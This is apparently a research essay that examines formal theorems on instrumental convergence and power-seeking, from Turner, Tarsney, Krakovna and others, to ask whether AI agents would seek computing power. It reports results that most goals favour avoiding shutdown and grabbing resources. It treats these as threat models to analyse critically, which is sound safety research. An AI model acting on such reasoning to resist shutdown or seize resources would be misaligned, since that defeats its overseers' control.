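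In an example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. Each turn, in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though 1s in some regions may count for more.

Suppose an agent starts with no energy. One region contains three 0s, each of which would be worth 1 to the agent if flipped, and another contains five 1s that it doesn't care about. If the agent uses only the first region, it has to burn one 0 to flip another, and it ends with a utility of 1. If it burns three bits in the second region, it can flip all three 0s and get 3. Every optimal strategy therefore burns bits in the second region. This would be true even if the agent valued each 1 there at 0.1, because all five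 would be worth only 0.5, and burning three of them raises the utility from the first region by 2.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that is indifferent to a region takes the region's useful resources, even when resources are plentiful elsewhere, unless extracting them would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because space has plenty of resources.

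Now suppose the bits in the second region are the memory of a computer that is about to finish calculating the best plan for the first. The agent still burns them as fuel, because it chooses from all feasible strategies at once and so already has the best plan. A computer that only calculates adds no feasible strategies, so it can't make possible anything worth more than $u$. If taking the computer uses no resources, some optimal strategy may include taking it, because having it does no harm, but another optimal strategy leaves it where it is. A computer that could operate machinery for flipping bits might be worth taking, since it could make new strategies feasible.

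#### Faster action as a substitute for computing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that bounded agents may have an incentive to seek computing power, to learn logical truths that are hard to compute, and to become more rational. They also argue that if an exact maximizer would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer very likely would too, provided it could work out how. This is reasonable for energy, which both agents can use, but it doesn't extend to computers for thinking, because the exact maximizer has no reason to want them for that purpose.

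Their stopgap is a resource that lets the agent act every turn instead of every hundredth turn. In the Bit Universe, this resource may be worth nothing, because only the final state counts and nothing changes while the agent waits. Unless it runs out of turns, a slow agent can reach the same final state as a fast one, so it wouldn't burn useful bits to speed up.

Faster hardware can be valuable when the agent has a deadline. Suppose a region contains 1,000 0s that will turn into Xs after 1,000 turns unless the agent flips them first, and the agent has plenty of energy. It can save 10 of them if it acts every hundredth turn and all 1,000 if it acts every turn, so the faster hardware is worth 990 bits. The faster hardware only lets the agent carry out more of its plan in time; it doesn't improve the plan.

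### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward that any policy can collect from state $s$, when each further step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor $\gamma$. The power of a state is the average of this value over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

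$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula leaves out $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A third option of the same kind would raise it to 3/4. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

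The result depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values among the states, rather than relying on one distribution.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, the two sides have no states in common, and the options on the right include a copy of every option on the left. Take a version of the reward function for which left is better. If we swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies, we get a version for which right is better. Different versions remain different after the swap, so right is better for at least as many versions as left is. If the right also has an extra option that could be the best, then for some reward functions, right is better for more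 versions than left is.

Similar reasoning applies to an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. Once shut down, it can only stay shut down, while a running agent can usually end up in many different states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

An action that leads to a state with higher POWER isn't always better. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of uniformly random reward functions, because the first is usually a detour.

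The formula for optimal value assumes that the agent already has the best policy for whichever reward function it gets, so it contains no term for finding that policy. The paper's introduction mentions Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis. But if a reward function gives reward only for a printed proof, and a proof exists that the agent can print, an optimal policy prints it without using computers to search for it.

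Turner and colleagues caution that their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize. For computing power, though, the conclusion changes, because limited agents have a reason to want computers that optimal agents lack.

### What a computer adds to POWER

To see how POWER treats a computer, we can split each state into two parts. Let $x$ describe everything except the computer, and let $c$ be 1 if the agent owns the computer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the computer only calculates. The agent's actions then change $x$ in the same way whether or not it owns the machine. If rewards depend only on $x$, any series of actions collects the same rewards in both cases, so for every such reward function

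$$V^*_R(x,1,\gamma) = V^*_R(x,0,\gamma).$$

The two states have the same POWER. If the agent buys the computer with money that would have kept other options open, its POWER falls.

The theorems use a wider class of reward functions, which can assign different rewards to two states that differ only in who owns the computer. This gives the computer some value. Suppose one agent has a computer and can keep it or permanently throw it away, while another has no computer and can never get one. Nothing else in their worlds can change. With uniform random rewards, the first agent has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has a POWER of 1/2. A brick would add the same amount, because in the model the computer is just another object that could affect the reward.

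A computer that runs a factory can add more to an agent's POWER than a brick can. If it gives the agent four lasting outcomes to choose from instead of two, it raises the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 4/5. This gain comes entirely from what the computer does in the world, so it counts as value from computation as a productive resource.

#### Power for an agent that doesn't know the best policy

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider agents that can't find optimal policies. One policy available to the paper's reader is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second kind of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. A function, pol, takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns that policy.

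Their example gives the agent $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, far too many to try. Its first action takes it left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that experiments at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. With uniform random rewards, the two sides compare as follows:

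| What the agent can do | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an optimal policy | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Reach every final state except the two that need a rare action | 2/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that learned which actions were the rare ones would raise its POWER on the right from 1/2 to 3/4, with no change in its environment. Turner and colleagues conclude that bounded agents gain power by improving pol as well as by moving to better states. This is the closest the paper comes to assigning a value to better reasoning.

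The definition still doesn't show that an agent would buy a computer. The function pol doesn't distinguish an agent that lacks information about its world from one that has the information but hasn't done the calculation, and a computer for thinking would help only the second agent. The definition also doesn't specify how pol depends on computing power. We could choose a pol that takes the rare actions only in states where the agent owns a computer. Buying one would then raise this kind of POWER, but only because we chose pol to produce that result. Such a pol would also be hard to describe as the best policy the agent knows about, because an agent that already knew which action to take after buying the computer wouldn't need to buy it. The theorem about going left or right concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't establish that most choices of pol would favour the purchase.

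### Satisficers and noisy choosers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that power-seeking tendencies don't require optimal choices. The paper starts with an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. An agent that maximizes utility chooses the ghost under two of them and a fruit under the other four.

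A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, which here are the utilities, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose that every setting that favours the smaller set has $n$ rearrangements that favour the larger set, and that all the rearranged settings are distinct. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2, because the ghost's utility can be swapped with that of either fruit.

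Many rules pass this test, including some that look far from rational:

| Rule | Assignments that favour a fruit | Assignments that favour the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with much more weight on higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

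An agent that minimizes utility avoids the ghost as often as one that maximizes it. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, so it isn't evidence that the agent reasons well.

These agents are also less limited than they sound. The theorem that covers them applies to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. A satisficer, the last agent in the table, accepts any option above a threshold, so it has to know which options qualify. The noisy chooser, called Boltzmann-rational, picks an option with expected utility $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{v/T}$, where a higher temperature $T$ means more randomness. The noise affects its choice, but the values of $v$ are exact. Neither agent is unsure of anything a calculation could settle, so a computer's output would not change its choice probabilities.

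One rule on their list resembles limited thinking. The agent draws $k$ options at random, with replacement, and takes the best of them. It knows the exact value of each option it draws, but it may miss better ones. With the three utilities from Pac-Man, it gets 5 on average if $k$ is 1, about 7.2 if $k$ is 2 and about 8.3 if $k$ is 3. A machine that raised $k$ from 1 to 2 would therefore be worth about 2.2 to the agent. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem holds for each fixed $k$, but none of the agent's options changes $k$. The theorem predicts that the agent will tend to end up in larger sets of outcomes, but it doesn't predict whether the agent would acquire the machine.

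#### Computing power used in training

Computing limits matter more in Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of learning. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores dangerous rooms and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room. No choice of item rewards could make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable through those rewards. Suppose the first room contains only a key, and a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the agent stays in the first room because the key has the higher reward, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

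Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will train agents that tend to seek power. More computing power in training could therefore strengthen this tendency. But their model can't show that the tendency leads agents to seek computing power, because it doesn't represent an agent getting more of it for itself. The designer supplies the computing power, and the rewards and the algorithm determine what the trained agent does.

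The same is true of a conjecture they make about value iteration, a method that approaches an optimal policy through repeated approximations. They expect it to produce power-seeking policies after some finite number of steps. This would extend the theory to policies produced by limited computation, but someone outside the model would still fix the number of steps in advance, and the agent couldn't obtain more.

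### When the goal comes from training

Counting all reward functions equally ignores designers' efforts to choose good ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded. They count only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. For the agent trained on CoinRun, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

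Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal consistent with training. Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down yields a reward once, while carrying on may let the agent return to some state repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal for one goal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the repeatable state gives another goal for which carrying on is better.

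This works only if the agent gives enough weight to the future. For example, if it can reach a state on its third step and stay there, the discounted number of visits to that state is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than one when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. If $n$ states meet the condition, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or about 91% for ten states.

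The proof also assumes that training picks a goal at random from the set, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications they would like others to relax.

They also assume that the agent acts optimally for its goal in the new situation. In their model, training determines what the agent wants but doesn't limit how well it reasons. The agent has never seen the new state or anything reachable from it, yet it chooses as though it had worked out every consequence of shutting down or continuing. If the choice were between accepting and refusing a computer, a similar proof would work only if accepting led to more states that the agent could keep returning to. A computer that only helped the agent think wouldn't meet this condition.

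### From a useful thing to one that agents pursue

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and returned to them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental goals often combine:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
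- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, let alone pursue it however much it harms others.

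The theorems partly avoid this objection. An expected-utility agent's utility function covers everything it cares about, including any concern for other people. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values a region's 1s highly enough doesn't burn them, although it still interferes with the region by flipping or burning its 0s. The theorems therefore describe what an agent would do after weighing all its goals. But applying them requires an assumption about which utility functions to expect. Someone with Thorstad's scruples has one of many possible utility functions, and rearranging the rewards will usually remove the scruples. Turner and colleagues accept that designers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

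Krakovna and Kramar narrow the range of goals, but they still leave the agent's attitude to unfamiliar states to chance. Thorstad thinks that broad training leaves much less to chance. Simple game-playing agents have learned to collect keys when their designers wanted them to open chests, but he doesn't expect a similar mistake from a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act if it really had that aim. Still, his point about breadth counts against the assumption that the new situation has nothing in common with training.

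The theorems don't establish Goal Realization for computers used to think, because such a computer can't improve the prospects of an agent that already has an optimal policy. They therefore give no basis for inferring Goal Pursuit. A theorem about bounded agents would have to show that more computing improves their prospects for a wide range of goals, that they can recognize this, and that they would give up other things to get more computing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies in part to Thorstad and counts cognitive enhancement among the ways to gain power, but its formal agents are also expected-utility maximizers.

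## Stating formally that agents seek computing power

A theorem about computing power would have to compare an agent's position with and without a computer, for a wide range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, provides a framework for such comparisons. The framework assumes less about the world and the agent's goals than the earlier power-seeking theorems do, and we can use it to work out how many agents would run a calculation before acting.

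### Decision trees and random goals

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance selects one with a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A strategy tells the agent what to do at each choice point, so it determines a probability for every outcome. This list of probabilities is called a lottery. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of all lotteries the agent can get from tree $t$, an agent with utility function $u$ gives the tree the value

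$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} \sum_{o} l(o)\,u(o),$$

where $l(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $l$.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must also give positive probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, and zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. A random agent maximizes expected utility with such a function and tosses a fair coin when two options are equally good.

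Suppose we rank trees by some measure, such as how much money the agent has in them. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence, according to what a random agent does when it has to choose between two trees:

- The measure is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the other.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree.
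- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked tree with probability 1.

Each definition has to hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets his conditions. He then measures power by the lotteries available to the agent, and proves how strongly each version converges:

| What the more powerful tree offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other tree, and more | Strict |
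| Every lottery in the other tree, with room to adjust it in any direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| The same as the second row, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

If a tree adds lotteries without removing any, no agent does worse by choosing it, and some agents prefer an added lottery to all the others. The remaining agents are indifferent and toss a coin, so more than half choose the larger set. If agents also have "room to adjust", they can move a little probability from any outcome to any other that they prefer, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent between outcomes gains something.

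### Better reasoning as free information

Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as getting more information from evidence the agent already has. Choosing to improve leads to a chance point with a branch for each thing the agent might learn. On every branch, the agent has the same actions as before, and the lottery for each action, averaged over the branches, equals that action's original lottery. The agent can always ignore what it learns, so its set of lotteries never shrinks. This result is closely related to Good's theorem on free information.

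Tarsney says this involves a bit of idealization. For computation, the important idealization is that the chance point has more than one branch. For a logically omniscient agent, it has a single branch with probability 1, and $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the same with or without the improvement. To get a larger set, we have to let the agent be uncertain about the result of a calculation. The probabilities in the tree must then be the agent's own, because the result isn't a matter of chance. The requirement about averages becomes Skyrms's condition on learning, which a bounded reasoner may fail to meet.

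### How many agents would compute the digit

Tarsney doesn't apply his framework to a calculation, so the figures below are not his. They concern the earlier bet on a digit of π, which the agent wins if the digit is 7. There are three outcomes, which are winning, losing and not betting. An agent that gives 7 a probability of 1/10 can choose among these plans:

| Plan | Win | Lose | No bet | Must compute first? |
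|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Bet only if the digit is 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Bet only if it isn't 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |

Computing the digit adds two lotteries and removes none, so by Tarsney's result, computing it is strictly convergent when doing so is free. But an agent that ranks "no bet" first will decline whatever the digit is, and one that ranks it last will always bet. Only an agent that ranks "no bet" between winning and losing gains from knowing the digit. Such an agent may prefer losing to winning, in which case it bets only if the digit isn't 7.

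Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be in the middle, so one third of random agents gain. (This assumes that no two outcomes have exactly the same utility. Such ties would lower the figure.) If the calculation is free, the other two thirds toss a coin, and the total share that compute is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the calculation lowers the agent's utility at all, every agent that was indifferent declines it, and at most one third compute.

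An omniscient agent already knows the digit. If it is 7, betting guarantees a win, and "bet only if the digit is 7" gives the same lottery. The agent therefore has the same set of lotteries available whether or not it computes. When computing is free, half of random omniscient agents do it, only because they break the tie at random. At any positive price, none do.

#### The effect of the price

To find out how quickly demand falls as the price rises, we need to say more about how the utilities are drawn. Suppose each is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For an agent with "no bet" in the middle, the gain from computing is the smaller of two quantities: 0.9 times the difference in utility between "lose" and "no bet", and 0.1 times the difference between "win" and "no bet". The share of agents whose gain exceeds a price $c$ is therefore

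$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{100}{9}\,c\right)^3$$

for prices up to 0.09, which is the most that any of these agents could gain.

Other decisions give very different results. Suppose an agent must press one of three buttons, which lead to three different outcomes, and only a long calculation would reveal which button leads where. Without the calculation, each button gives every outcome a probability of 1/3. With it, the agent can have whichever outcome it likes best. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome for certain absolute power. Here every random agent gains from the calculation, and most gain a lot:

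| Price in utility | Compute in the π bet | Compute with the buttons | Omniscient agents, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.09 | 0% | 91% | 0% |

In the bet, an agent that wants "no bet" can already have it, and no computer can improve on that. With the buttons, the calculation helps an agent get whichever outcome it wants. The difficulty of the calculation doesn't explain this difference, since both cases could depend on the same digit of π. Tarsney admits that treating compute as an all-purpose resource takes a good deal of idealization. Compute used for deliberation is such a resource in the button case but not in the bet.

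### Whether the result is trivial

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that some claims about power are true only because of how people define it. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then of course it is useful. But free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, and we shouldn't conclude that superintelligent machines will spend their time acquiring either.

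Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but gives two reasons to take them seriously. First, they imply that any random agent will accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to reach a position that offers room to adjust every lottery in any direction. Second, they cover several goals on the usual lists at once, including survival and information. Unlike the definition Gallow criticizes, Tarsney's definitions of power don't refer to what a particular agent wants.

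The π bet can be used to calculate how much risk a bettor should take to learn the digit. Suppose an ordinary bettor, who gains 8 by winning and loses 2 by losing, can learn the digit only by running a risk $p$ of losing 2 immediately. If she avoids that loss, she learns the digit and bets only if it is 7, which is worth 0.8 to her on average. She should take the risk if $0.8(1-p) - 2p > 0$, or if $p$ is below about 29%. An omniscient bettor already knows the digit, so she should accept no risk to learn it. This difference between the two bettors doesn't follow from the meaning of "useful".

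Gallow's objection is stronger against the claim about free computing, which holds simply because an agent can ignore a result it doesn't need. The objection doesn't apply to the figures for a positive price, but those range from 0% to nearly 100%, so they don't support a general claim either.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue, much as Thorstad separates Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit. In an example that applies directly to computing, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own cognition would only delay the delivery.

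#### Agents that care how they get an outcome

The three outcomes in the π bet don't specify whether the agent ran the calculation. Gallow argues that we shouldn't leave out such details when predicting what real agents will do, because an agent might care about them. If we include this one, there are six outcomes, such as "win after computing" and "win without computing", and the plans available without computing are no longer a subset of those available with it.

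Tarsney's result about relabelling still applies. If we swap each outcome for the matching outcome that involves computing, the two plans that don't need the digit become two of the four plans open to an agent that computes. A random agent is therefore at least as likely to compute as not. But if all six utilities are independent and uniform, only about 51% of agents compute, compared with 50% of omniscient ones. Most agents choose according to whether they happen to like the outcomes that involve computing, and the digit's usefulness adds about one percentage point.

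Gallow finds a similar bias towards options that allow more choices later, but not towards cognitive enhancement in general. He also shows that when there are several options and utilities are normally distributed, random agents favour those that leave less to chance. He suspects that cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance, because an agent won't know what it will choose once its cognition improves. But enhancement doesn't have to leave more to chance. An agent can decide beforehand to bet only if the digit is 7, and this plan has two possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, just as betting immediately does. Gallow's suspicion is more plausible for a large upgrade, when the agent can't list the plans that will become available.

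### The claim with its conditions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares left for future work the question of when bounded agents would start to pursue convergent instrumental goals. For computing power, we can at least write down the conditions. Let $G(U)$ be the gain from the extra computing for an agent with utility function $U$, before subtracting the price, as given by the value-of-information formula.

An agent that maximizes expected utility by its own probabilities will choose more computing power for deliberation, rather than go without it, if:

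1. It is uncertain about a fact that calculation could settle, and the answer could change what it does.
2. It represents what the extra computing would do, including how its later choice would depend on the result.
3. It trusts the result, and expects to act on it in pursuit of its present goals.
4. The price, measured in utility, is less than $G(U)$.
5. Nobody else makes it worse off for having done the thinking.

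Computing power is a convergent instrumental goal for a class of agents if these conditions hold for most of the utility functions those agents might have, in a wide range of situations. With utilities drawn as above, the calculation about the buttons meets this standard even at a price of 0.09, while the calculation in the π bet doesn't meet it at any positive price.

#### What a theorem could derive

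We could prove part of the condition about uncertainty as a theorem. For any limit on running time, some questions take a computer longer than that to settle, so every bounded agent leaves some calculable facts unsettled. But the agent may not be uncertain about them, since an agent that was wrongly sure the digit in the π bet wasn't 7 would see no reason to check. Once we specify a decision and a way of drawing utilities, we can also derive how often the answer matters, which in the π bet is one third of the time. We still have to assume which decisions agents will face. Gallow knows a natural way to spread probability over an agent's possible desires, but not over its possible decisions.

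A formal statement that agents seek computing power has to assume that the agent has a model of its own computing. Tarsney's framework builds this in, because the tree already contains the branches that follow an improvement and the agent knows the whole tree. An agent without a self-model would work from a tree that lacks those branches, however useful the upgrade would be. A theorem might show that agents with such a model do better than others, which would give designers a reason to build them, but that is a different claim.

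Trust follows from the theorems about logical inductors, but only for beliefs and only in the long run. Tarsney simply assumes that his agents are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximizing expected utility.

We can use the agent's utilities and probabilities to calculate what it gains from more computing power, but the drawbacks of getting that power depend on the world and on what the agent wants. Gallow points out that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so any claim that the drawbacks are small is partly a claim about its desires. If we draw goals at random, some agents will want to give up the resources that computing power requires. We therefore have to assume that the agent values what it gives up, such as money it could use for something else.

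That assumption makes convergence harder to prove, because each option then offers lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of trees and still be convergent in his sense. In one version of his example, an agent can either rule out one of three outcomes, leaving the others with a probability of 0.5 each, or raise one outcome's probability to 0.6, leaving the others at 0.2 each. If two outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and the third is worth 0, ruling out the bad one has an expected value of 1, and raising the probability of a good one has an expected value of 0.8. If only one outcome is worth 1, the expected values are 0.5 and 0.6. Which option most agents choose depends on which kind of agent is more common. An agent deciding whether to spend its savings on a computer may face a similar trade-off.

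An agent will also usually have more than two options. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People favour round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034 but still very unlikely. Similarly, agents might choose a computer more often than any single alternative and still seldom choose it.

The condition that nobody penalizes thinking concerns the agent's surroundings, so no theorem about the agent alone could establish it. Gallow describes an agent that cares only about paperclips and has already received 100 of them if a reliable predictor expected it to hand over 1 later. The agent will learn the prediction before deciding whether to hand over the 1, unless it gives up 90 paperclips now. If it follows evidential decision theory and chooses afresh at each stage, it will refuse once it knows the prediction, so it expects to end up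 with nothing. If it gives up the 90 to avoid learning the prediction, it expects to end up with $100 - 90 - 1 = 9$. If it could commit itself to handing over the 1 whatever it learned, it would keep 99 and have no reason to avoid the information. The same figures apply if the agent would learn the prediction by calculating it on a new computer, so an agent that couldn't commit itself would give up 90 paperclips to avoid having the computer.
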